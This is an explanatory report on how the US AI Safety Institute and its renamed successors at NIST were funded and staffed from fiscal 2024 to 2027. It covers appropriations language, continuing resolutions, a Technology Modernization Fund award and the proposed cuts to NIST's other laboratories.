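# Budget and staffing of the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI

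## The institute, its three names and how a unit of NIST is funded

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. The office still exists, under its third name, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, keeps official time and writes voluntary technical guidelines. The AI unit does similar work. It tests models whose developers agree to the testing, writes guidance on how to measure and secure AI systems, and assesses foreign models, including Chinese ones.

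The unit's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks. Staff lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. They check adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden behavior planted in a model) and compare American systems with foreign ones. They also represent the United States abroad against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, offices in Washington and San Francisco, and a reporting line straight to NIST's director. According to NIST's news pages, the unit evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026. More recently, it asked for public comment, through February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning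 how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

The unit is not a regulator. It cannot fine companies, delay releases or order anyone to hand over a model. NIST writes that leading companies voluntarily let the unit evaluate their most capable models before release. Unlike many regulators, the unit has no licensees to charge fees. Companies can also stop taking part if they find its testing slow or ill-informed, whereas firms must answer a regulator however few staff it has. Money and skilled people therefore matter more here than at an agency with legal powers, because they are most of what the unit has to offer.

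### Founding, and survival of the order behind it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023 (the date given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code). An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and it can assign work to agencies but cannot give them money. Days later, the administration announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary reference page.

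Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the order assigned NIST work on safety guidelines, synthetic content and international engagement. The Commerce Department wanted the institute to carry out much of this work. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), answers NIST's request for advice on these assignments.

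Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) dates the end of Biden's AI policies to "immediately upon returning to office." The institute continued, however. On June 10, 2025, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told the agency's outside advisory committee that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to reform the institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would stay within NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

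The institute could continue after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 because the order had given it assignments but was not its legal basis. The Commerce Department had created the institute inside NIST, an agency that Congress already funded. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also directs NIST to work on AI standards and guidelines (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). The assignments under the order lapsed, but NIST kept its statutory role, its employees and the money that Congress had appropriated.

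Because Congress had passed no law establishing the institute, a commerce secretary could rename it, redirect it or wind it down without new legislation. Lutnick renamed and redirected it in June 2025.

### The three names

| Name | In use | Origin of the name |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 | Founding by the Commerce Department under Biden |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to September 2026 | Reorganization by Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
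| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since about September 30, 2026 | Executive Order 14434, on federal terminology |

The newest name comes from a change of vocabulary across the executive branch. Trump had argued at the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then asked followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Trump signed the resulting order on September 29, 2026, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

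According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. SI keeps the legal definition that the 2020 act gave AI, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. Trump also gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition to Congress. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, so the renaming did not reduce any sum that Congress had already provided for "AI" work. Budget papers from before the order still refer to CAISI.

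The unit's name had changed by September 30 at the latest, the day after the signing. NIST last updated the unit's careers page that day, and the page uses the name CAISSI. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST first published under the older term, has a modification time of 3:49 p.m. on the same day.

A plain swap of terms would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Somebody reordered the words as well, perhaps to keep the acronym close to the old one. The duties hardly moved. A task list that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and innovation policy, printed in 2025 reappears on the unit's current page almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI". One of the few other differences is that the unit now works with "NIST staff" on international standards, where the earlier text had NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. (The larger change of mission came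 in 2025, with the move from AISI to CAISI.)

### How money reaches the unit

The unit depends mainly on money that Congress provides to NIST one fiscal year at a time. A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026. Planning starts more than a year ahead. NIST sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the secretary's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The president then sends Congress a budget request for the whole government. The request isn't binding, and Congress can give an agency more or less than the president asked for, or fund a program that the president wanted to end.

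The House and Senate appropriations committees each draft a bill and amend it at a meeting called a markup. The two versions usually differ, so a House figure for NIST is an initial proposal that may change in negotiation with the Senate. NIST has money to spend only after both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it into law as an appropriation.

Congress often fails to pass appropriations by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, and instead passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's funding level and generally bars them from starting new activities. An established laboratory can operate this way for some months, but a young unit that is meant to grow has to wait until the resolution ends, which can take the full year.

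An authorization is a law that establishes a program or sets the level of funding that Congress may later provide. A law authorizing $10 million a year for the unit would add nothing to its budget until Congress appropriated the money. Authorization still has some value, because an office that exists in statute is harder for a commerce secretary to abolish.

After enactment, the agency prepares a spending plan that divides the money among its programs, which officials elsewhere in the executive branch then review. This can take a long time. In mid-June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still listed NIST's fiscal 2026 plan as "under Executive Branch review." Thomas Gates runs NIST's budget office, and Christopher Szakal directs its policy and planning staff. Their timeline shows three budgets in progress at once: fiscal 2026 money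 in the spending-plan stage, the fiscal 2027 request before Congress, and the fiscal 2028 request in preparation.

### Why the place of a number matters

An appropriations act typically gives NIST's laboratories one large sum for a whole account, with few instructions on how to split it. The appropriations committees publish an explanatory statement alongside the act, in which they set out how they expect the agency to divide the money. If there is a figure for a small unit such as CAISI, it is usually in that statement.

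A figure in the statement carries less legal force than the same figure in the act. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered the Indian Health Service's decision to end a program for disabled children and move the resources elsewhere. Congress had funded the service through a lump sum, and the committees had mentioned the program only in their reports and hearings. The Court held that an agency may divide a lump sum as it sees fit within the limits of the statute, and that committee documents do not bind it. The agency would not have had this choice if the act had said that a set amount "shall be" for the program. Congress can also make the statement's figures binding by adopting them by reference in an act.

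Agencies mostly follow explanatory statements because the committees that write them also write the next year's bill, and an agency that ignores them can expect to be penalized. Appropriations acts also commonly require an agency to notify the committees before it moves more than a modest amount from one purpose to another within an account, which is called reprogramming. These practices protect the amounts in a statement, but only as long as the committees keep watch and the administration wants to stay on good terms with them. NIST may be able to give the AI unit more than the statement mentions, by taking from other laboratory work, or less.

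### NIST's three accounts and its misleading total

Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) covers the laboratories and the AI unit's annual funding. Industrial Technology Services helps manufacturers. Of its $212 million, $175 million goes to the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise smaller firms, and the rest goes to Manufacturing USA, a group of manufacturing research institutes. Construction of Research Facilities (CRF) pays for NIST's buildings. The figures below, from Gates and Szakal, are in millions of dollars.

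| Account | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | Directed to outside projects, FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS (laboratories) | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 405.3 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0.0 |
| CRF (buildings) | 87.8 | 385.9 | 257.9 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 663.2 |

NIST's 2026 budget was $1,847.1 million, about 60 percent more than the year before, but NIST could not use most of the increase. Of the total, $663.2 million (36 percent) was congressionally directed spending, which members of Congress assign to outside projects that they name, often in their own states and districts. This money passes through NIST's accounts to those recipients, and NIST cannot use it to hire AI researchers or repair its own buildings.

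Without the directed money, NIST's budget was $1,183.9 million, up 2.3 percent from fiscal 2025, when the accounts held no directed spending. The whole increase went to NIST's own facilities, whose funding grew by $40.2 million. The AI unit competes for a share of laboratory funding, which fell by $13.3 million, or about 1.6 percent, to $843.9 million, even though NIST's total with directed money looked like a record.

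Directed projects also distort comparisons for fiscal 2027. Trump's request of $854.0 million was 54 percent below the enacted total, but 28 percent below it once the directed projects are excluded. The House markup gave the STRS account $1,000.0 million against a request of $729.2 million, but $274.6 million of the House figure was for outside projects. The remaining $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories was slightly less than the president had requested. Gates and Szakal list the AI unit as one of the few things the administration wanted to enlarge within that shrinking laboratory budget, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

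## Yearly appropriations from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

Congress has specified a yearly amount for the unit twice, "up to $10 million" for both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Biden requested much more for fiscal 2025, as did Trump for fiscal 2027. Congress let Biden's request lapse and had not decided on Trump's by the start of December 2026. NIST's laboratory funding, which includes the unit's money, fell from $890.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $843.9 million in fiscal 2026.

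### Fiscal 2024: a start-up sum from NIST's existing budget

Biden's budget request for fiscal 2024 could not include the institute, because the Commerce Department announced it a month into that fiscal year. The first request came from four senators, the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. On January 5, 2024, they wrote to the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that drafts the Commerce Department's funding to request $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Young, 2024).

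They also wrote that they understood NIST would use the $10 million to hire experts in red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and in evaluating what models can do. NIST would also use it to speed up work on testing environments, help form a joint research center, and support a consortium of outside organizations, which had about 200 members by March.

Congress agreed to the sum in March 2024, but only as a maximum. Senate Democrats' press release *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives it as "up to $10 million", and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it a down payment. The four letter writers left out "up to" when they welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Because the wording set no minimum,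 NIST could have given the institute $4 million and still followed the instruction.

Nor did the $10 million enlarge NIST's budget. Szakal explained the source of the money in June 2024, in an earlier edition of the Gates and Szakal briefing that he gave alone. NIST would reprogram up to $10 million of the $857 million it already had for its laboratories. Congress had in effect given NIST permission to spend part of its laboratory money on the institute, in a year when it was also cutting that money. The effect on the other laboratory programs follows from Szakal's figures, in millions of dollars:

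| | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratory funding | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| AI Safety Institute | 0.0 | up to 10.0 | up to +10.0 |
| Everything else in the laboratories | 890.5 | as little as 847.2 | as much as −43.3 |

If NIST used the full $10 million for the institute, funding for everything else in the laboratories fell 4.9 percent in one year. It would have fallen 3.7 percent without the institute, so most of the loss had other causes. NIST kept 16 programs and activities at their 2023 level, including quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and measurement services, so the loss had to fall on the other programs.

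The total for the STRS account rose from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million despite the cut to the laboratories, because money for outside projects more than tripled, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million.

### Fiscal 2025: a large request and a frozen budget

Biden sent Congress his fiscal 2025 request, also in March 2024. It included a $47.7 million increase for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, nearly five times the maximum the institute could receive for 2024. According to Szakal, NIST planned to invest in the institute and build on its work under Executive Order 14110. It would set up infrastructure for testing AI systems, develop benchmarks, write technical guidance and help organizations adopt risk-management practices.

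Biden asked for $975.0 million for the NIST laboratories, $117.8 million more than they had in fiscal 2024. Without the AI increase, they would still have gained $70.1 million, so this time the institute could have grown without cuts elsewhere at NIST.

The same request is also reported as $65 million and as $50 million. The $65 million comes from the White House's budget text, which *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* (Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways et al., 2024) quotes. It covers AI across the whole Commerce Department, but the text describes the institute as one use of the money, so the figure is easily mistaken for the institute's own request. If the department counted only new money, NIST's increase accounts for $47.7 million of the $65 million, leaving $17.3 million for AI work elsewhere in the department. The $50 million is most likely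 $47.7 million rounded up.

The $47.7 million was an increase on top of whatever NIST already spent, and it also covered NIST's other duties under the executive order, so it is not quite a budget for the institute.

Kraprayoon and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that the United States was falling behind its allies in government expertise on AI testing. Britain had started its own AI Safety Institute with £100 million (about $126 million at the time), more than ten times the American sum. That ratio probably overstates the gap, since it compares a start-up fund with a single year's funding. But Biden's whole increase would have equaled only 38 percent of the British fund.

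Congress passed a continuing resolution that lasted through the end of fiscal 2025 and never voted on the request in a regular appropriations act. The laboratories received $857.2 million, the same as in 2024, and Congress did not enact the proposed $47.7 million.

What the institute itself received is harder to pin down. Because a full-year continuing resolution carries the old level forward without a new explanatory statement, Congress set no separate 2025 figure for it. The best estimate is the 2024 arrangement continued, so at most $10 million from NIST's laboratory money, unless NIST chose to move more. (A one-time award from the Technology Modernization Fund came on top.)

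NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51.0 million of the agency's 2025 appropriation as money for AI, a category that covers the institute and all of NIST's other AI work. By the end of the year, NIST had obligated only $38.2 million (that is, committed it to salaries, contracts, grants and other costs). For 2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million against an appropriation of $56.0 million, which implies that it carried over about $14 million. AI made up 6 percent of the laboratories' 2025 funding but about 17 percent of the money the account carried into 2026.

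NIST's AI work as a whole ended 2025 with more unspent money than Congress had ever allowed the institute in a year. The budget line doesn't separate the institute from the rest of NIST, so the leftover money could have belonged mostly to other AI programs. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a bigger appropriation alone would have produced a much bigger institute that year, since an agency that can't hire or sign contracts can't spend extra money.

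### Fiscal 2026: a floor for AI and a ceiling for the center

Trump's first full budget request would have cut NIST's funding to $831.9 million, a decrease of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported a cut of $325 million. Both figures are right, but for different baseline years. The request was about $628 million below NIST's 2024 total of $1,460 million, which included outside projects, and $325 million below its 2025 total of $1,157 million, which included none. The smaller figure is the better measure of what NIST itself stood to lose.

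The proposed cut to NIST's laboratories was $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. That is about 17 percent of their 2025 funding. Congress rejected most of the cut. In July 2025 a House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, more than the agency had received the year before. The final act gave the laboratories $843.9 million, a cut of 1.6 percent.

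The two appropriations committees released the compromise text for fiscal 2026 on January 5, 2026, after a record-long government shutdown, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The House passed it by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on January 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). By then, 114 days of the fiscal year had passed.

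In the explanatory statement, the committees directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through the center. As in 2024, the wording was "up to", though people often omit this when they repeat the figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) includes it.

Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for the center, so the center was not guaranteed any money. NIST could have spent $55 million on AI, none of it through the center, and still complied with the wording of both instructions, though nobody seems to have wanted that.

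It is less clear how firmly the ceiling binds NIST. The act provides that the explanatory statement "shall have the same effect" as one from a House-Senate conference committee (Congressional Record, 2026). This gives the statement the usual standing of such documents but does not make its figures law. However, according to Federal Budget IQ, Congress barred agencies from cutting or reprogramming any program listed in the statement without the committees' prior approval, and required them to submit spending plans within 45 days.

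That put the deadline at March 9, but the 2026 plan was still under executive-branch review in mid-June. CAISI's share depends on how NIST divides a lump sum, so it is more exposed to such delays than a program with its own line in the act.

NIST's 2027 submission lists an existing base of $11 million for the center and an enacted $56.0 million for the AI line for 2026, each $1 million more than in the explanatory statement. NIST doesn't explain the difference. The simplest reading is that it put slightly more than the minimum into AI and counted the addition toward the center. If so, it treated "up to $10 million" as a guide. On either figure, the center had between 1.2 and 1.3 percent of NIST's laboratory funding.

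The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the center's 2026 budget at $15 million. It adds the $10 million appropriation to half of the $10 million Technology Modernization Fund award, which it spreads over 2025 and 2026. That is a fair estimate of what the center could spend in the year, but a third of that money was temporary.

#### Could NIST simply move more money?

IFP argues that NIST could shift existing funds to the center. It estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of the STRS account, and much of the center's work now overlaps with AI work in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST has done this before, when it launched the institute with reprogrammed funds. Moving one percent of the 2026 laboratory budget, or $8.4 million, would nearly double the center's appropriation.

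IFP is probably right that this is the fastest route to more money, but the money would have to come from elsewhere in NIST. The laboratories had already absorbed a cut in 2024, a freeze in 2025 and another small cut in 2026, all while prices rose. Under the 2026 act, NIST would also need the appropriations committees to approve a reprogramming, and those committees had just set a ceiling of $10 million.

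### The fiscal 2027 request: growth inside a shrinking laboratory budget

The administration asked for a much larger center for 2027. The increase appears as $16 million in some documents and $17 million in others, so the proposed total is either $27 million or $28 million. IFP uses $27 million, while Gates and Szakal show growth from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's submission makes it possible to trace the gap:

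- NIST requested $16.053 million in new money for the center. Added to a base of $11 million, that makes $27.1 million, which NIST rounds to $27 million.
- NIST also added $0.947 million to the AI line for inflation. The two additions come to exactly $17.0 million, and $11.0 million plus $17.0 million is $28.0 million.

Gates and Szakal counted all of the inflation money as the center's, but it was for all of NIST's AI work, which had a 2026 budget of $56.0 million. The $27 million figure is therefore better, though the difference is too small to change any conclusion.

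NIST assigned $11 million of the increase to rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. It assigned another $5 million to researching and publishing evaluations of leading models, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The plan also included 34 new positions. Pay and benefits would take only $5.1 million in the first year, about a third of the increase, partly because NIST assumed that new staff would start over the course of the year. Most of the rest was for research contracts, other outside services, communications and utilities, and equipment.

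NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, it expected the center to publish eight rapid evaluation reports on leading models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the center would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. The extra $16 million would therefore pay for four more reports in the first year, along with whatever the center learns and doesn't publish. The number of reports is a crude measure of value, since one report on a dangerous capability could matter more than ten routine ones.

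IFP thinks the sum is too low. It estimated how many staff the center would need for each task assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Lutnick's announcement. It based these estimates on conversations with testing organizations and on comparable bodies such as Britain's institute. It put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support, and added overhead, contracts and computing. It estimated that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year and one equipped for every task would cost $84 million.

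By IFP's estimate, the request would pay for the limited version with $1 million left over. IFP adds that the administration wrote its request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models with a much greater ability to carry out cyberattacks. IFP campaigns for a bigger center, and the Action Plan's assignments are recommendations, so an administration could skip some. Still, IFP's lower figure is close enough to NIST's request to suggest that $27 million is a modest budget for the work.

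#### What the other laboratories would lose

Unlike Biden, Trump proposed to enlarge the center while cutting the laboratories around it. The laboratories' total, including the center, would fall 13.6 percent, from $843.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $729.2 million in fiscal 2027. Without the center, which would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, the total would fall 15.8 percent, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million. If the center's 2027 figure is $27 million instead, that cut is 15.7 percent.

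NIST's other AI work would escape. The cut to programs outside AI is therefore a little steeper, at 16.7 percent. NIST lists the proposed changes by program, here in millions of dollars:

| Laboratory program | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including the center | 56.0 | 73.0 | +30% |
| Measurement services | 78.9 | 80.2 | +2% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3% |
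| Next-generation communications | 47.2 | 43.1 | −9% |
| Center for Neutron Research | 53.3 | 45.3 | −15% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 43.4 | 35.9 | −17% |
| Resilience and fire research | 51.2 | 42.2 | −18% |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | 253.1 | 204.5 | −19% |
| Exploratory measurement research | 25.4 | 20.0 | −21% |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −31% |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 57.4 | 38.0 | −34% |

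The $16.053 million for the center was the only program increase in NIST's request. Measurement services would get only an inflation adjustment. The largest cut in dollars would be to fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, which is NIST's core mission.

The center's increase accounts for less than half of these cuts. If the administration had left the center at $11.0 million and kept the same total, NIST's other laboratory work would still have lost about 14 percent. Although the center would be exempt from the cuts, they could still hurt it. It tests models for biological and chemical risks, and the request would cut the budget for NIST's biologists by a third, so the center might have fewer experts at NIST to consult just as it began to hire.

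### The House bill, and a year that began on a stopgap

On April 21, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations sent House appropriators a letter asking Congress to raise funding for NIST and the center above the 2026 level, without naming a sum (ARI, 2026). The signers included IFP, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. No House member signed the letter, though it is sometimes mistaken for one from House members.

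A House Appropriations subcommittee approved a bill on April 30, and the full committee adopted it on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (University of Washington, *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*). Two days later, the committee sent it to the full House as *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The accompanying report, the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026), provides "up to $15,000,000" for the center, 50 percent more than the 2026 ceiling and a little over half of the request. Under a new requirement, NIST would have to use the same money to run a grant program on hardware security for AI chips and secure ways of verifying their location, and then develop voluntary standards from the results. The committee did not limit the size of the grants, so it is unclear how much of the $15 million would be left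 for testing models.

In neighboring paragraphs, the committee also asked for a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their life and public guidance on the security of open-source models, both within 180 days of enactment. It gave no separate sum for either. NIST could assign some of this work to other staff, but the committee placed the framework among the efforts it supports "through CAISI".

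The House figure looks like little or no growth over IFP's estimate of $15 million for the center's total 2026 budget. That estimate includes $5 million of Technology Modernization Fund money that, by IFP's accounting, runs out with fiscal 2026. The House bill would replace this temporary money with an appropriation and add a grant program. Recurring money would make it easier for the center to plan permanent posts, but the bill would fall far short of paying for the 34 new positions and doubled output in NIST's plan.

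Under the House total, funding for the rest of the laboratories would fall 14.7 percent from the comparable 2026 figure, slightly less than the 15.8 percent cut in the request. The total for laboratory work is $725.4 million, which leaves $710.4 million after subtracting $15 million for the center. The committee also told NIST to spend at least as much on quantum science as in 2026. If that means the $90.0 million in NIST's table, the programs without such protection would lose about 16.5 percent on average.

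Congress rejected most of a similar cut the year before, but for 2027 the House committee cut total laboratory funding by about $119 million, slightly more than Trump had requested, and trimmed the one increase. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* gives the same figure for the drop in NIST's research funding.

The Senate could undo much of this in negotiation, but it was slower to act. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, fedbudgetguy's running record of the bills, listed the House committee's votes in May but nothing yet for the Senate. In June, Roll Call reported on a House bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center but not appropriate it.

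With the regular bills unfinished, Congress turned to a stopgap unusually early. The House cleared a continuing resolution on September 1, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). It funds the government through December 11, 2026. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* (2026) gave the same deadline when lawmakers returned to Washington on November 30.

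Lawmakers were not close to a full-year deal. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had still not completed the 12 annual appropriations bills. Mike Rounds, who signed the 2024 letter asking for the institute's first $10 million and now sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that he expected another continuing resolution into February or March. The White House had reportedly suggested March 31 as the end date, and some Democrats wanted it to end in February.

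A stopgap funds the unit at roughly the 2026 rate. If NIST spreads the $11.0 million base evenly over the year, the unit would get about $2.2 million for the 72 days from October 1 through December 11. An extension to March 31 would bring the total to about $5.5 million for half the fiscal year. Congress could write an exception into the next resolution, and the White House sent Congress a list of requested exceptions. Those that Trapnell names are for defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and wildfires.

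A delay would hurt the unit even if Congress later granted the whole request. NIST would have six months or less to sign contracts, buy equipment and start hiring, instead of the full year it had planned on. The money carried over from 2025 suggests that some of the funds would go unspent that year.

The table below lists the requests and outcomes in millions of dollars. The last column is the unit's funding divided by NIST's laboratory funding, excluding congressionally directed spending.

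| Fiscal year | Requested | Outcome for the unit | NIST laboratory funding | Unit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.0, by four senators | Up to 10.0, reprogrammed from NIST's base | 857.2 | Up to 1.2% |
| 2025 | 47.7 more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | No separate figure; 2024 level carried forward by continuing resolution | 857.2 | About 1.2% at most |
| 2026 | 831.9 for all of NIST | Up to 10.0 in the explanatory statement; 11.0 in NIST's accounts | 843.9 | 1.2% to 1.3% |
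| 2027, president's request | 27.1 in NIST's submission; 28.0 in its slides | Not enacted | 729.2 | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| 2027, House committee | | Up to 15.0, including a chip-security grant program; not enacted | 725.4 | Up to 2.1% |
| 2027, as of early December 2026 | | Roughly the 2026 rate, through December 11 | Roughly the 2026 rate | About 1.3% |

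## One-time money and bills to authorize more

Congress has never set aside more than $10 million a year for the unit. The executive branch's Technology Modernization Fund made the largest addition to that in July 2024, awarding the institute $10 million, as much as Congress had allowed it for all of fiscal 2024.

### The Technology Modernization Fund award

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017, mainly so that agencies could replace outdated computer systems without waiting for a new appropriation. According to the fund's *2024 Annual Report*, agencies compete by sending proposals to a board of senior federal executives, and the fund releases money as projects reach their milestones. Much of that money came from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, which gave the fund a one-time $1 billion. MeriTalk reported that the fund had awarded most of it by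 mid-2024.

The institute was an unusual recipient because it had no old system to replace. Other awards that year paid for moving the National Labor Relations Board's case files to the cloud and rebuilding Weather.gov. The fund justified this award by the institute's potential to help other agencies. After asking for AI proposals and receiving 40 inquiries, the fund's managers concluded that every civilian agency wanted guidance on using AI. With one central testing office, agencies would not each have to solve the same security problems alone. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, announced the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, citing savings of "billions of dollars" for the government but giving no calculation.

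NIST was to spend the money on evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, guidance on managing risk, and technical research. As IFP points out, the award's purpose, helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, was narrower than the center's later mission. The restriction probably mattered little in practice. For example, a tool that measures how well a model writes malicious code is useful both to an agency buying the model and to one worried about an adversary using it.

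#### Grant or loan

NIST has to pay money back to the Technology Modernization Fund, so IFP is right on the main point when it calls the award a loan. The fund's project record, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists the award's repayment status as 20 percent. This means NIST has already returned 20 percent of the total expected repayment, according to the definition in the fund's *Our investments*. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called the award a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

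"Loan" may still overstate the debt, because the record doesn't give the total that NIST owes. After the 2021 infusion, the fund's board allowed some agencies to repay only part of their awards, and the record marks this award as drawing on American Rescue Plan money. If NIST owes the full $10 million, it had returned $2 million by April 2026. If it owes half, it had returned $1 million. (The 2017 law normally gives agencies up to five years to repay, so 20 percent would fit the first of five equal payments, though that is a guess about the schedule.)

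The repayments have to come from NIST's other money. Full repayment over five years would cost NIST $2 million a year, nearly a fifth of the center's $11 million base for 2026. NIST could cover this from other parts of its budget, but if it charged the center, the award would amount to an advance on later appropriations. An advance was useful in 2024, when the institute was new and Congress had capped its funding. But it would be a bad deal if those later appropriations didn't grow, and so far they haven't.

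When Stevens welcomed the award, she similarly argued that serious investment in AI safety needs "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked appropriators for another $10 million for the institute but had not received it.

#### How $10 million becomes $15 million

Some sources, such as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, give the center's fiscal 2026 budget as $10 million, which is only the appropriation. IFP's figure of $15 million also includes half of the award.

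IFP splits the money evenly over two years as a bookkeeping convention, but NIST seems to have spent it more slowly. By April 2026, 21 months after the award, the fund had transferred all $10 million, but NIST had obligated only $6.2 million. That averages a little under $300,000 a month, or about $3.6 million a year. Adding that to an appropriation of $10 million or $11 million gives $13.6 million to $14.6 million for 2026 before any repayment, slightly below IFP's figure.

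At the same pace, the remaining $3.8 million would have lasted into spring 2027. But it may have expired sooner, because Congress made the American Rescue Plan money available only through September 2025. It is unclear whether that deadline also applied to money the fund had already transferred to NIST.

Once the award is gone, the unit will have to rely on its appropriation. A continuing resolution won't replace the award, because it extends regular appropriations and not one-time awards. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so losing $5 million a year is equivalent to losing about 14 people. NIST may have avoided losing staff if it spent the award on contracts and equipment, but then it would have less money for computing and outside expertise.

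### Other money within the executive branch

IFP lists several ways for the administration to support the center without a new appropriation. NIST used the largest, a shift of money within its laboratory account, to launch the institute. The extra $1 million in the center's 2026 base may have come from a second, much smaller shift.

Another possible source is the Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which pays for one-time costs and which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. The department could use it to buy computing capacity for the center or to cover a build-up until appropriations arrive. But salaries recur every year, so an employee hired with this money would soon need another source of pay, the same weakness the Technology Modernization Fund award had.

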